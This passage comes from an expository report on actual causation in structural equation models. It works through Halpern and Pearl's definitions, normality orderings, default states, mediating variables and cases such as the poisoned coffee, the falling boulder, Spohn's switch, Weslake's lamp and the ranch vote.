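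Recording times can also produce unwanted causes. In another version, a noise makes Suzy throw slightly late, so her rock hits at time 1.5, still ahead of Billy's. Halpern and Pearl add variables for a hit and a broken bottle at that time. The noise is a cause of the bottle breaking at 1.5, as it should be, but under the 2005 definition it is also a cause of BS₃ = 1. To show this, we remove the noise and hold BS₁ and H₂ at their actual values of 0. Suzy's rock then hits at time 1, but the bottle stays whole because BS₁ is held at 0, and no other rock hits it, so BS₃ = 0.

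In their final version, Halpern and Pearl avoid this result by forbidding settings in which a rock hits the bottle without breaking it. Using the variable K would prevent the problem, because the noise affects only when the bottle shatters, not whether it does. Lewis would need neither remedy, since he counts events that delay an outcome as causes of it.

### How strong a push, how hot a fire

In the stuck door example, the push variable needed three values (none, normal and hard) because a normal push sets off the burglar alarm without opening the door. If the homeowner pushes hard, the push causes the door to open and the alarm to sound, but pushing hard rather than normally makes a difference only to the door. Philosophers have disagreed over whether the push and the hard push are one event under two descriptions, as Donald Davidson held, or two events, as Jaegwon Kim and Lewis held. Halpern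 and Hitchcock call this a pseudoproblem and see the useful task as building a model that describes the effects of interventions correctly and unambiguously.

The next example, invented for this report, applies the same idea to an outcome. Lightning and a match both start fires in the forest, and F now records the fire's intensity: 0 for no fire, 1 for a moderate fire and 2 for an intense one. In the first version, their effects add up, so F = L + ML. In the second, lightning produces an intense fire with or without the match, and the match alone produces a moderate one.

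| L | ML | F when the sources add up | F when lightning alone gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both events actually happen, so F = 2 in both versions. When the sources add up, removing either one lowers F to 1, so the lightning and the match both pass the but-for test for F = 2. Neither passes it for "there is a fire", because removing either one still leaves a moderate fire. The finer variable turns a case of overdetermination into one where both events are needed, but it gives them the same status.

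In the second version, it can. Removing the lightning lowers F to 1, so the lightning is a cause of F = 2. The match is not a cause of F = 2 under the 2005 definition. With lightning, F is 2 whether or not the arsonist drops the match, and without lightning the match can raise F only to 1, so no contingency satisfies both parts of AC2. But the match is a cause of "there is a fire", for the same reason as in the disjunctive model.

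So intensity distinguishes two candidate causes only if it varies with the source, and the verdict still depends on how we describe the outcome. We also can't use the finer variable to determine whether the match was a cause of there being a fire at all. Both fires may have spread through the forest, with the match's fire adding too little to change the intensity. Or the lightning's fire may have consumed everything before the match's fire could spread. The second table of values is consistent with both possibilities, and only a variable for how far the match's fire spread would distinguish them.

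### Outcomes described too finely

If an outcome is described precisely enough, almost everything counts as a cause of it. Lewis raised this objection to his own theory. If a full stomach slows the absorption of poison, the exact time of a victim's death depends on his dinner as well as on the poison. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so does the gravity of Billy's rock, which the theory was supposed to exclude as a cause.

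Lewis first replies that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box with a little dust in it empty. He concedes that this is not enough, because the two throws might be so similar that removing Suzy's would also make only a tiny difference. But her throw could still make much more of a difference than Billy's, and Lewis thinks we ordinarily speak of this large difference in degree as if it were all or nothing. If Billy's throw mattered about as much as hers, Lewis would call it a joint cause.

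The 2005 definition has no degrees, but it allows a different reply, which Halpern and Pearl illustrate with an example from Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire in May's electrical storms, and the forest burns in June's storms instead. Bennett found it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl give the fire variable three values: no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June. The rain is then a cause of the June fire but not of there being a fire, since there is no contingency in which the forest burns with the rain and survives without it.

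The same reasoning applies to the poisoned dinner. Eating it is a cause of the victim dying late in the evening rather than early, but not of his dying, because whether he dies depends on the poison and not on whether he has eaten.

This reply requires rejecting the principle, which can seem obvious, that whatever causes a fire in June thereby causes a fire. Halpern and Pearl reject it, while Lewis counts an event that changes when or how something happens as a cause of that thing. Halpern and Pearl's position fits what people say about the rain and the dinner better than Lewis's does. But it makes the answer depend more on how the outcome is described, because a modeller who asks only about the exact time of death will still find that the dinner was a cause.

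The choice of values can also rule out a trivial cause. Lewis accepts that a man's birth is a cause of his death and says that we seldom mention it because it is too obvious. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a variable that is 1 if Jones dies shortly before his eightieth birthday and 0 if he lives on. Both values presuppose that he was born, so his birth cannot be a cause of his death in this model. The theory is less settled for continuous quantities such as time and heat. According to *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), Halpern and Peters extended structural models to continuous variables without defining actual cause.

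Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, argues that influence is the wrong thing to measure. Pam is locked in a room with a single button, and Bob in a room with a vast switchboard. Vic is strapped to a chair and covered with electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and Vic is electrocuted. Pam plainly caused the shock, though it would have been the same however she pressed the button. Bob did nothing, but he could have strengthened the current or sent it through different electrodes, so small changes in his behaviour would have greatly changed the shock. In a structural model with the exact current as the outcome, Bob's inaction would pass the but-for test for the same reason.

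One could reply that Bob's operating a switchboard is too distant an alteration of his watching. Schaffer answers that we compare Pam's pressing the button with her standing by, so we should also be willing to compare Bob's watching with his operating a switchboard. The switchboard could also respond to the slightest movement of his hand. Schaffer thinks the relevant difference is that a physical process runs from Pam's hand to Vic and none runs from Bob's.

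A magical version of the story removes Pam's influence altogether. She presses a magic button at noon to electrocute Vic, Bob sets his magic switchboard to do the same at six, and by a law of magic the first spell of the day takes effect at midnight. Without Pam's spell, Bob's would have electrocuted Vic at the same moment and in exactly the same way, so recording the death in more detail would not help. Lewis's treatment of the major does not help either, because it relied on the major being able to give a different order, and Pam's button can cast only one spell. To single out Pam's spell, Halpern and Pearl would have to add variables for which spell took effect, as they did for Merlin and Morgana.

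## 2005 to 2017: identical equations, different verdicts

In the bottle story, the added variables distinguish two candidate causes. In 2005 the philosopher Eric Hiddleston published a problem involving two stories. The same equation fits both, but people reach different verdicts about what caused what in each. Hitchcock's 2007 version became the standard one. Some researchers concluded that a definition of actual cause needs information about what is normal, which the equations do not contain. Others thought the modeller had just left out a variable.

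### The poison that never went in

An assassin has a lethal poison but at the last minute decides not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote that would have neutralized the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Halpern expects most people to deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, since there was no poison to neutralize.

The obvious model has three variables, defined below. The victim dies only if the coffee contains poison and no antidote, so VS = A ∨ B. The equation for two children throwing rocks at a bottle is the same except for the letters.

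| Role in the equation | Two rocks | Poison and antidote | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| first input | Suzy throws (ST) | the assassin withholds the poison (A) | 1 |
| second input | Billy throws (BT) | the bodyguard adds the antidote (B) | 1 |
| output | the bottle shatters (BS) | the victim survives (VS) | 1 |

Models that have the same equations and values once we rename the variables are isomorphic. The most informative comparison is with the version of the rock story in which both rocks hit at the same moment. In that version, it is natural to call each throw a cause, as McDonald notes in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, and the three-variable model seems to leave nothing out.

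The antidote is a cause under the 2005 definition. Under the contingency that the assassin adds the poison (A = 0), the victim survives with the antidote and dies without it. The victim also survives with the antidote if we leave A at 1, so both parts of AC2 hold.

Any definition that uses only the equations and the values must treat Billy's throw and the antidote alike, because renaming BT as B and BS as VS changes nothing that the definition uses. The same was true of the two fires at the house. Neither the throw nor the antidote is a cause under the but-for test, and both are causes under the 2005 definition. A revised definition that still uses only the equations and the values cannot exclude the antidote without also excluding Billy's throw.

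The model describes the coffee accurately. It meets Hitchcock's two basic conditions, because its variables have the right values and its equation gives the right result for every intervention. Either we are wrong to think the two stories differ, or a model can be accurate and still be unfit for finding causes. According to McDonald, everyone writing on the problem has chosen the second option.

The philosopher Ned Hall saw a general problem behind such examples. Suppose a family sleeps peacefully while a patrol guards the neighborhood. If the patrol stops a burglar, it causes the family to sleep undisturbed. If no burglar comes, the patrol is only a safeguard. Hall argued that definitions based on structural equations would count the patrol as a cause in both cases.

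### Default states

Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, concluded that these definitions fail because they do not distinguish a system's default states from deviations. A default state is, roughly, one that a thing stays in unless something acts on it. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, used the same distinction to say when the simple but-for test is good enough.

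Hitchcock calls the network of variables connecting a candidate cause to an outcome self-contained if, roughly, nothing in it departs from its default state unless something earlier in the network does. In a self-contained network, our judgments about causes follow the but-for test. In other networks they may not, and if the outcome also does not depend on the candidate, we need one of the more elaborate theories.

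For the antidote, the network consists of B and VS. By default, nobody adds an antidote and the victim stays alive. If B returns to its default while A keeps its actual value of 1, the victim lives, so VS also takes its default value. The network is therefore self-contained and the but-for test applies. The victim would have lived without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause.

For Billy's throw, the defaults are that Billy does not throw and the bottle stays whole. If Billy does not throw but Suzy does, the bottle shatters even though nothing in Billy's network has departed from its default. The network is therefore not self-contained, and Billy's throw can still count as a cause under a rule that allows contingencies. The equations are the same in both cases, but the output 1 stands for a default state in one and a deviation in the other.

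Hitchcock did not claim that this settles what causation is. He suspected that no coherent concept lies behind our intuitive judgments, only several factors that influence them in conflicting ways. Hall had also proposed a new theory. Hitchcock (2009) offered counterexamples to it in a reply also titled *Structural Equations and Causation*.

### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

In 2008 Halpern added normality to the Halpern-Pearl definition, and Halpern and Hitchcock developed the idea in a 2015 paper. The idea draws on psychology and law. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller had observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional about what led to it. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also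 have got them home on time, but we blame the traffic.

Here, a world is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables. A normality ordering ranks worlds, though it may leave some pairs unranked, and s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. Only clause AC2(a) of the definition of cause changes. It already required a world in which the candidate cause is absent, the contingency holds and the outcome does not happen. The revised clause also requires this witness world to be at least as normal as the actual one.

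To show that the antidote is a cause, we need the world A = 0, B = 0, VS = 0, in which the assassin poisons the coffee, nobody adds an antidote and the victim dies. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so this world is less normal than the actual one and the antidote is not a cause. In the corresponding world of the rock story, neither child throws and the bottle stays whole. That is at least as normal as two children smashing a bottle, so both throws remain causes.

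The world A = 0, B = 0, VS = 0 is also the only one that could show the assassin's restraint to be a cause. If the ordering rules this world out for the antidote, it rules it out for the restraint too, and then nothing in the model caused the victim to survive. Some people may accept this, since coffee drinkers normally survive.

The source of the ordering is less clear. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that "normal" can refer to moral obligations, social conventions, what is typical of a kind of thing, or statistical frequency. They consider all of these relevant and accept that a modeller must now justify the ordering as well as the variables and equations. McDonald objects that a complete theory would have to specify which norms count and what to do when they conflict. Experiments have found that people's causal judgments can depend on rules about who may take pens from a department office.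 If such rules help determine what caused what, causation is not independent of us.

Halpern also considers a universe in which poisoning is common or accepted. There, the witness world would no longer be abnormal, so the antidote would count as a cause of the victim's survival even though this cup contained no poison. But the antidote would still have nothing to neutralize in this cup. The ordering gives the expected answer for the original story, but apparently not for the reason people would give. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also criticizes the arguments for adding such an ordering.

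### A variable for neutralized poison

People who deny that the antidote saved the victim usually point out that it did not neutralize anything. The model can record this. Let PN be 1 if the antidote neutralizes poison, which requires both to be in the coffee:

- PN = ¬A ∧ B
- VS = A ∨ PN

The victim now survives if the assassin withholds the poison or the antidote neutralizes it. For every combination of A and B, VS has the same value as before.

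| Situation | A | B | PN | VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poison, no antidote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison and antidote | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison and antidote, with PN set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The antidote is no longer a cause under the 2005 definition. The argument is the same one that excluded Billy's throw, with PN in place of BH. A contingency that leaves PN free must include poison in the coffee, and under AC2(b) we can then reset PN to its actual value of 0. The last row shows that the victim then dies despite the antidote.

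The assassin's restraint, by contrast, is a cause. If we hold PN at 0 and add the poison, we again get the last row. The new model is the richer bottle model with the variable for Suzy's hit removed and the restraint in place of Suzy's throw.

The added variable and the normality ordering therefore give the same verdict on the antidote but different verdicts on the assassin's restraint. It isn't obvious which verdict on the restraint is better. We would not normally credit someone with saving a life by deciding against murder, but the victim did live because nobody poisoned the coffee, and this assassin came close to poisoning it.

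Including PN also meets Hall's challenge about safeguards. If the assassin poisons the coffee, the third row of the table describes what happens. Without the antidote, the second row would apply and the victim would die, so the antidote passes the ordinary but-for test. The same model therefore counts the antidote as a cause only when there is poison. In the sleeping family example, a variable for whether the patrol stops a burglary would likewise make the patrol a cause only when there is a burglary to stop.

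### Was the first model too poor?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue from this case and others that a theory of causation does not need defaults or normality. They think the three-variable model of the poisoning is impoverished. As McDonald quotes them, they require a model to include "enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation being modelled". The neutralizing of the poison is part of that structure. The model of the two simultaneous rocks omits no comparable event, so it can be adequate even though it uses the same equation as the impoverished model of the poisoning.

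On this view, the poison case shows a mistake in modelling, and the definition can stay as it is. Blanchard and Schaffer also argue that building norms into the theory makes it psychologically implausible.

Halpern agrees that adding PN is arguably the better way to treat the antidote, but he doesn't agree that normality is dispensable. He had already replied to a 2013 version of the argument. He points out that people do seem to take normality into account, and that it allows a theory to rank causes as better or worse by how normal their most normal witness world is.

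One of his examples comes from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. A Republican wins by a huge margin in a district where neither Jack nor Jill votes. Jack would normally have voted Republican but thought his vote would not matter. Jill would normally have voted Democrat but was disgusted with the process. Without normality, the Halpern-Pearl definition counts both abstentions as causes of the victory, because if enough Republican voters had switched sides, a Democratic vote from either Jack or Jill would have changed the result. But a Democratic vote would be very unusual for Jack and normal for Jill, so Jill's abstention is the better cause. Ranking works better here than the strict requirement on witness worlds, because both witness worlds also need many loyal Republicans to switch sides, which is abnormal.

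Halpern had proved that a modeller can always avoid the 2005 change to AC2(b) by adding variables, but he noted that nobody had proved that adding variables can always avoid the need for normality. He thought normality might handle some cases that no number of extra variables could.

### When a model must include a mediating variable

Blanchard and Schaffer concede that "don't use impoverished models" is vague. If we add variables only until a model gives the verdict we expect, we cannot use the model to check that verdict. McDonald tries to replace the idea of essential structure with a test that does not mention causal intuitions.

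The test concerns variables that lie between two others. Suppose only Suzy throws a rock at a window, and the model has one variable for her throw and one for the window breaking. If we add a variable for her rock hitting the window, the hit depends on the throw and the breaking depends on the hit. The equation for the breaking no longer includes the throw, because her throw makes no further difference once we know whether the rock hit. McDonald says such a variable fully mediates between the throw and the breaking.

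PN, by contrast, only partially mediates between the assassin's choice and the victim's survival. It depends on whether the assassin adds the poison, and survival depends on it, but A remains in the equation VS = A ∨ PN. McDonald's principle of Evident Mediation requires a model to include every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables, provided that the model would still be accurate with the event added. A modeller may leave out events that fully mediate, and any finite model has to omit many of them because so much happens between a cause and its effect.

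McDonald defends the principle on the grounds that definitions of actual cause hold some variables fixed and let others vary. The assassin's choice makes a difference to whether the victim survives only if we hold fixed that no poison is neutralized, and whether any is neutralized depends on that choice. Without PN, the definition has nothing to hold fixed. The same reasoning supports the standard treatment of the bottle. The model needs a variable for Billy's rock hitting because it partially mediates between Suzy's throw and the shattering, but it can omit the variable for Suzy's rock hitting because that one fully mediates.

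McDonald argues that the principle does not require endless additions. Striking a cue ball sinks the eight ball only if nothing blocks it, but a model of the shot needs a variable for blocking only if it already has a variable for an obstacle. If nothing is there to block the ball, whether it gets blocked does not depend on whether anyone strikes it, so a variable for blocking would not mediate between the strike and the result. Likewise, if the bodyguard had not added any antidote, a model with variables only for the assassin's choice and the victim's survival would not need PN, because nothing could neutralize the poison.

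It can be hard to know whether a model omits a partial mediator. McDonald suggests looking for an obvious one and checking whether the model gives intuitive verdicts. This brings intuition back as evidence, though not as part of the definition. McDonald admits this is not ideal, but adds that anyone who rejects a verdict by claiming that a variable is missing would have to produce that variable.

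Adding a full mediator can also change the verdict. In the case of the loaded gun, where D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, the variable E for B firing the gun that A loaded replaces both A and B in the equation for D. E is a full mediator, so Evident Mediation does not require the model to include it. McDonald uses a definition that Hitchcock proposed in 2001, which allows any contingency that leaves the variables on the path from the candidate cause to the outcome at their actual values. Without E, A's loading is a cause because of the contingency in which B shoots and C does not. With E, the loading is not a cause, because that contingency changes E from 0 to 1, which the definition forbids.

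McDonald notes in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that no principle for choosing variables has universal support beyond basic requirements, such as that the model be accurate.

### The hiker and the boulder

A case from Hall is harder to handle by adding variables. A boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it coming and jumps clear. The boulder both threatened his life and, by alerting him, removed the threat, a structure Hall calls a short circuit. Few people would say that the boulder caused him to survive.

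Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, compares it with a vote on a tax-cut bill that needs one more supporter. Donors have paid both Sammy and Tammy. Sammy votes yes, which leaves Tammy free to vote no and avoid angering her constituents. This is ordinary preemption, and the donations to Sammy caused the bill to pass. Gallow gives equations for two networks of idealized neurons with these structures, and the table applies them to the stories.

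| Variable | Equation | Tax vote | Boulder | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | from the context | donors pay Tammy | no other rock falls | 1 |
| C | from the context | donors pay Sammy | the boulder comes loose | 1 |
| B | A ∧ ¬C | Tammy votes yes | the hiker's path stays clear | 0 |
| D | C | Sammy votes yes | the hiker jumps | 1 |
| E | B ∨ D | the bill passes | the hiker survives | 1 |

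If we hold B at its actual value of 0 and change C to 0, then D = 0 and E = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. In the tax vote, the bill fails if Tammy still votes no and the donors do not pay Sammy. The donations are therefore a cause, as they should be. In the other story, the hiker dies if the boulder stays where it is but his path is blocked anyway, so the boulder coming loose is a cause of his survival.

The model already has variables for the danger and for the jump, so we cannot blame this on the model leaving out how the outcome came about. We could add another variable, N, for the jump saving the hiker, with N = D ∧ ¬B and E = B ∨ N. But if we hold B at 0 and keep the boulder in place, the hiker does not jump, so N is 0 and he still dies.

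Under the 2005 definition, no added variable that leaves the dependences among the existing variables unchanged can reverse this verdict. If B is held at 0 and the boulder stays in place, the hiker still dies, which satisfies AC2(a). AC2(b) holds automatically because the contingency keeps B at its actual value. Adding PN could stop the antidote from counting as a cause only because the argument for the antidote required a counterfactual contingency, in which the assassin poisons the coffee. The short circuit is thus the kind of case Halpern suspected, which no number of extra variables will resolve.

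A model with fewer variables does better. Suppose we leave out A and B and say that the hiker survives if the boulder stays put or he jumps, so E = ¬C ∨ D. If the boulder stays put, he survives whatever else we change, so its coming loose is not a cause of his survival. Adding B makes it an unwanted cause, because we can then block his path even if the boulder stays put. Adding a variable for Suzy's rock in flight likewise made her throw a cause of the window staying intact. B replaces C in the equation for survival, so it is another full mediator that is not harmless.

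McDonald considers a similar case with poison. A bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into a king's coffee. An assassin who is obliged to poison the king but does not want to kill him sees this and adds the poison, knowing it will do no harm. The antidote neutralizes a threat that arose only because of the antidote. McDonald points out that adding a variable for neutralized poison does not stop the antidote from being a cause. Blanchard and Schaffer still favor adding it, because the model can then represent the antidote failing to work and so leading to the king's death. They suggest that any remaining error lies in the definition of cause.

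One can also accept the verdict that the antidote was a cause. It did neutralize poison in the king's coffee, and we may hesitate to call it a cause only because the bodyguard deserves no credit for removing a danger that his own accident created. This argument is more persuasive for the antidote than for the boulder. McDonald concedes that theories with defaults keep an advantage for anyone who insists the antidote was not a cause.

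Default values distinguish Gallow's two stories. Tammy voting yes and the bill passing are deviations, whereas a clear path and a living hiker are defaults. Gallow builds a theory on this distinction but admits that any such theory is incomplete without an independent account of which states are defaults.

A normality ordering gives a less certain answer. For the tax vote, one witness is a world in which the donors pay nobody and the bill fails, which is at least as normal as the actual world. For the boulder, one witness is a world in which a different rock falls, the hiker does not jump and he dies. A rock falls in the actual world too, and a modeller who ranks the two worlds as equally normal must still count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. To avoid this, the modeller has to explain why a rock that kills a hiker is less normal than one he dodges.

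## 2014 to 2016: one equation, two stories

A normality ordering can exclude a contingency only if it is abnormal. Several of the cases critics brought against the 2005 definition involve switches or votes, and one position of a switch is usually as normal as another. Halpern first presented a single treatment for these cases at a conference in 2014.

He starts from a case in which the definition seems to count too many causes. He then looks for a second story with the same variables, equation and actual values, in which the unwanted cause looks like a real one. If such a story exists, the naive model must leave something out, because it fits both stories and the definition therefore gives the same verdict for both. Finally, he adds variables that describe how the outcome comes about in each story and applies the definition again. The poisoned coffee and the two rocks already formed such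 a pair, but the idea of looking for a second story whenever a verdict seems wrong is new.

### Spohn's switch

One case comes from a 2008 email by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A and B are alternative causes of C, and a switch S connects only A to C when S = 0 and only B to C when S = 1. The equation is C = (¬S ∧ A) ∨ (S ∧ B), and all four variables are actually 1.

B passes the but-for test, since B is the connected source. The switch fails it, because turning the switch to 0 would connect A instead and C would still be 1, but it counts as a cause under the contingency A = 0. Both verdicts seem right, but A also counts as a cause, even though the switch disconnects it from C. Under the contingency S = 0, C is 1 if A is on and 0 if A is off. With A on, C is also 1 if we leave the switch at 1, because B is then the source. Both parts of AC2 therefore hold.

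In Halpern's alternative story, B is the switch. If B = 1, C comes on when at least one of A and S is on. If B = 0, C comes on only when A is on and S is off. The formula is C = (B ∧ (A ∨ S)) ∨ (¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S). It looks different from Spohn's formula but gives the same result for all eight combinations of values, because both reduce to A ∨ S when B = 1 and to A ∧ ¬S when B = 0. A structural equation specifies only the value of C for each combination of A, B and S, so the two stories have the same naive model. In the alternative story, it seems reasonable to call A a cause, because B = 1 lets either A or S turn C on, and both are on.

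The added variables describe the two ways in which C can come on in each story:

- In Spohn's story, D = ¬S ∧ A, E = S ∧ B and C = D ∨ E.
- In the alternative story, D′ = B ∧ (A ∨ S), E′ = ¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S and C = D′ ∨ E′.

In Spohn's story, D is actually 0 and E is 1. A can affect C only through D, so any contingency that makes C depend on A must set E to 0. Under AC2(b) we can then set D back to 0, and C is 0 even though A is on, so A is no longer a cause. B still passes the but-for test. The switch is a cause because, if we hold D at 0, setting the switch to 0 makes C 0 too.

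In the alternative story, D′ is actually 1 and E′ is 0. A still counts as a cause under the contingency S = 0. With A off, D′ and E′ are both 0, so C is 0. With A on, D′ is 1, and resetting D′ or E′ to its actual value changes nothing. B and S also remain causes.

### Weslake's lamp

The philosopher Brad Weslake describes a lamp with three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be in position −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on (L = 1) if at least two switches are in the same position. A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. It seems that B and C light the lamp and that A, which matches neither, contributes nothing.

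Moving B or C to 0 would put all three switches in different positions, so each of them passes the but-for test. But the 2005 definition also counts A as a cause, under the contingency that B is at 1:

| Situation | A | B | C | Switches that agree | Unused position | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | −1 | −1 | B and C, at −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only A moved | 0 | −1 | −1 | B and C, at −1 | 1 | 1 |
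| Only B moved | 1 | 1 | −1 | A and B, at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B moved | 0 | 1 | −1 | none | none | 0 |

With B at 1, the lamp is on if A is at 1 and off if A is at 0. If A is at 1, the lamp stays on when we return B to −1. Defaults do not help, since no position is the default.

In Halpern's alternative, the lamp comes on if at least one position is unused. With three switches and three positions, a position is unused exactly when at least two switches agree, so the equation is the same. Now A does seem to matter. The lamp is on because no switch, including A, is at 0. If A had been at 0, the lamp would still have been on, but the reason would have been that no switch was at 1.

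For Weslake's lamp, the added variables are TWO(−1), TWO(0) and TWO(1), where TWO(i) is 1 if at least two switches are at position i. The lamp is on if any of these variables is 1. In any contingency that leaves the lamp off when A is not at 1, moving A to 1 can turn it on only by making TWO(1) equal to 1. But TWO(1) is 0 in the actual case, and setting it back to 0 turns the lamp off. So A is not a cause, while B and C still pass the but-for test.

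For the alternative lamp, NOT(i) is 1 if no switch is at position i, and the lamp is on if any of these variables is 1. Under the contingency B = 1, the lamp is on because NOT(0) is 1, which is also its actual value. Setting variables back to their actual values cannot turn the lamp off, so A remains a cause, along with B and C.

### Five votes on a ranch

Clark Glymour and colleagues published a more elaborate case in 2010. Five people on a ranch, a₁ to a₅, vote on whether to go on a round-up (1) or stay at the campfire (0). Three rules determine the outcome O:

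1. If a₁ and a₂ agree, their vote decides.
2. If a₂, a₃, a₄ and a₅ all agree and a₁ votes differently, a₁'s vote decides.
3. Otherwise, the majority decides.

The first two people vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it. By rule 1, they go.

| Situation | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | A₅ | Deciding rule | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
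| a₁ changes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| a₂ changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a₂ and a₃ change | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the naive model, all five votes are causes of the round-up, including the three against it. The vote of a₁ is a but-for cause. The vote of a₂ is a cause under the contingency that a₃ votes for the round-up. The vote of a₃ is a cause under the contingency that a₂ votes against. In that case, if a₃ also votes against, only a₁ is in favour, and the outcome under rule 2 is the round-up. If a₃ votes in favour, rule 2 no longer applies, and the majority vote is to stay at the campfire. If we return a₂'s vote to its actual value while a₃ votes against, rule 1 gives O = 1, as AC2(b) requires. The same argument works for a₄ and a₅.

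Halpern notes that this argument already involves different rules producing the same outcome, and he adds the rules to the model. M₁, M₂ and M₃ record the outcome that each rule gives, or 2 if the rule does not apply. O equals M₁ if M₁ is not 2, M₂ if M₁ is 2 but M₂ is not, and M₃ if both are 2. The actual values are M₁ = 1, M₂ = 2 and M₃ = 0.

The votes of a₁ and a₂ are still causes. For a₂, we hold M₂ at 2, so when a₂ votes against the round-up, the decision passes straight to the majority. The vote of a₃ can affect the outcome only through rules 2 and 3, so the contingency must stop rule 1 from deciding. When a₃ votes against, as actually happens, we can then usually restore M₂ to 2 and M₃ to 0, which gives O = 0 and violates AC2(b).

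A contingency can block this argument by fixing M₃ at 1. Suppose M₃ is fixed at 1, a₁ votes against the round-up, and a₂, a₄ and a₅ vote for it. If a₃ votes in favour, rule 2 gives O = 0. If a₃ votes against, rule 2 does not apply and O = M₃ = 1. Under the 2001 definition, a₃'s vote against is still a cause of the round-up, even with the rules in the model. The 2005 definition rejects this contingency because the round-up must also happen when only part of the contingency is applied. If only a₁ changes, the majority keeps everyone at the campfire. So the expected verdict depends on both the new variables and the stricter clause.

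The alternative story describes the voting rule differently. There is a round-up in either of two cases:

- a₁ votes for it, unless a₂ votes against it and exactly one of a₃, a₄ and a₅ votes for it.
- a₁ votes against it, but a₂ and exactly two of the other three vote for it.

These conditions give the same outcome as the three rules for all 32 combinations of votes. With a variable for each condition, all five votes are causes. Halpern says only that this no longer seems so unreasonable, and it is hard to have a firm intuition about such a contrived rule. But the alternative shows that the three dissenting votes can help prevent an exception from applying.

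### Why the added variables change the verdict

In all three cases, the disputed cause counts as a cause only under a contingency that departs from the facts. The added variables show whether the outcome then comes about through a mechanism that actually operated.

| Case | Disputed cause | Contingency | Mechanism in the original story | Mechanism in the alternative story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | A = 1 | S = 0 | D, actually inactive | D′, actually active |
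| Lamp | A = 1 | B = 1 | TWO(1), actually inactive | NOT(0), actually active |
| Ranch | A₃ = 0 | A₂ = 0 | rule 2, actually inactive | first condition, actually active |

If the mechanism was actually inactive, under AC2(b) we can switch it off again, and the outcome disappears. If it was active, returning it to its actual value does not remove the outcome. This is also why Billy's throw stops being a cause once the model includes a variable for his rock hitting the bottle.

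The method does not work for every such pair. The tax vote and the falling boulder also share their equations and values, but adding variables cannot stop the boulder from counting as a cause of the hiker's survival, because it counts as one without any contingency that departs from the facts.

The three cases support the 2005 definition because, once the mechanisms are in the model, it gives the expected verdict in the original story as well as in the alternative one. An alternative story alone would not be enough, since a defender of almost any definition could make an odd verdict look acceptable by inventing a sufficiently strange device or voting rule.

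### Replacing a variable or leaving it outside

Halpern also compares two models of a simplified case from Hall. In the first, B depends only on A, and E depends only on D. All four variables are 1, and D is clearly not a cause of B. The second model replaces A with X, which is 1 if A and D agree and 0 otherwise, so B is 1 exactly when X = D. With X held at 1, changing D to 0 changes B to 0. D therefore becomes a cause of B, a result Hall calls "plainly silly".

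Halpern replies with two stories about an opinion poll. In one, Alice asks Betty which party she prefers and David asks Edward. David's report that Edward prefers the Democrats has no effect on what the pollsters record for Betty. In the other, nobody asks Betty, but Xavier talks to Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward prefer the same party. The pollsters work out Betty's preference from Carol's information and David's report, so it is reasonable to say that David's report caused them to record Betty as a Democrat.

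This answers the charge that the verdict is silly in every story, but it does not make the two models equally good for the same story. If Alice did ask Betty, the model with X misrepresents how the pollsters got their information, even though it contains enough to work out what Alice reported.

For elections, the important change to the model may be in which variables the modeller treats as given. Livengood considers a vote in which 17 people choose candidate A, 2 choose B and none choose C. The 2005 definition counts each vote for B as a cause of A's victory, because it allows the vote to be tested under a contingency in which eight of A's supporters switch to C. A then wins by 9 votes to 8, with 2 for B, but if one of B's supporters also switches to C, A and C tie at 9. If A and B were the only candidates, a vote for B could not be a cause of A's victory, because the only alternative would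 be a vote for A.

One remedy is to make the votes of firm supporters exogenous. If most of A's voters would never switch, the contingency is no longer available. Halpern calls this "somewhat draconian" because loyalty comes in degrees, and he considers normality arguably more natural. He also treats loyal votes as exogenous to explain why people say that Ralph Nader cost Al Gore the US presidential election in 2000 but not that Gore cost Nader the election. If the model takes enough loyal supporters of Gore and George W. Bush as given, the remaining votes could have made Gore the winner but not Nader.

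### What the added variables stand for

Halpern calls variables such as D, TWO(1) and M₁ "structuring" variables because they help someone organise a causal story. He thinks they can be useful even if they have no physical counterpart. His example is a circuit for Spohn's case, with places for batteries at A and B, a switch at S and a bulb at C. The bulb lights if there is a battery at A and the switch points left, or a battery at B and the switch points right. According to Halpern, nothing in this circuit corresponds to D or E.

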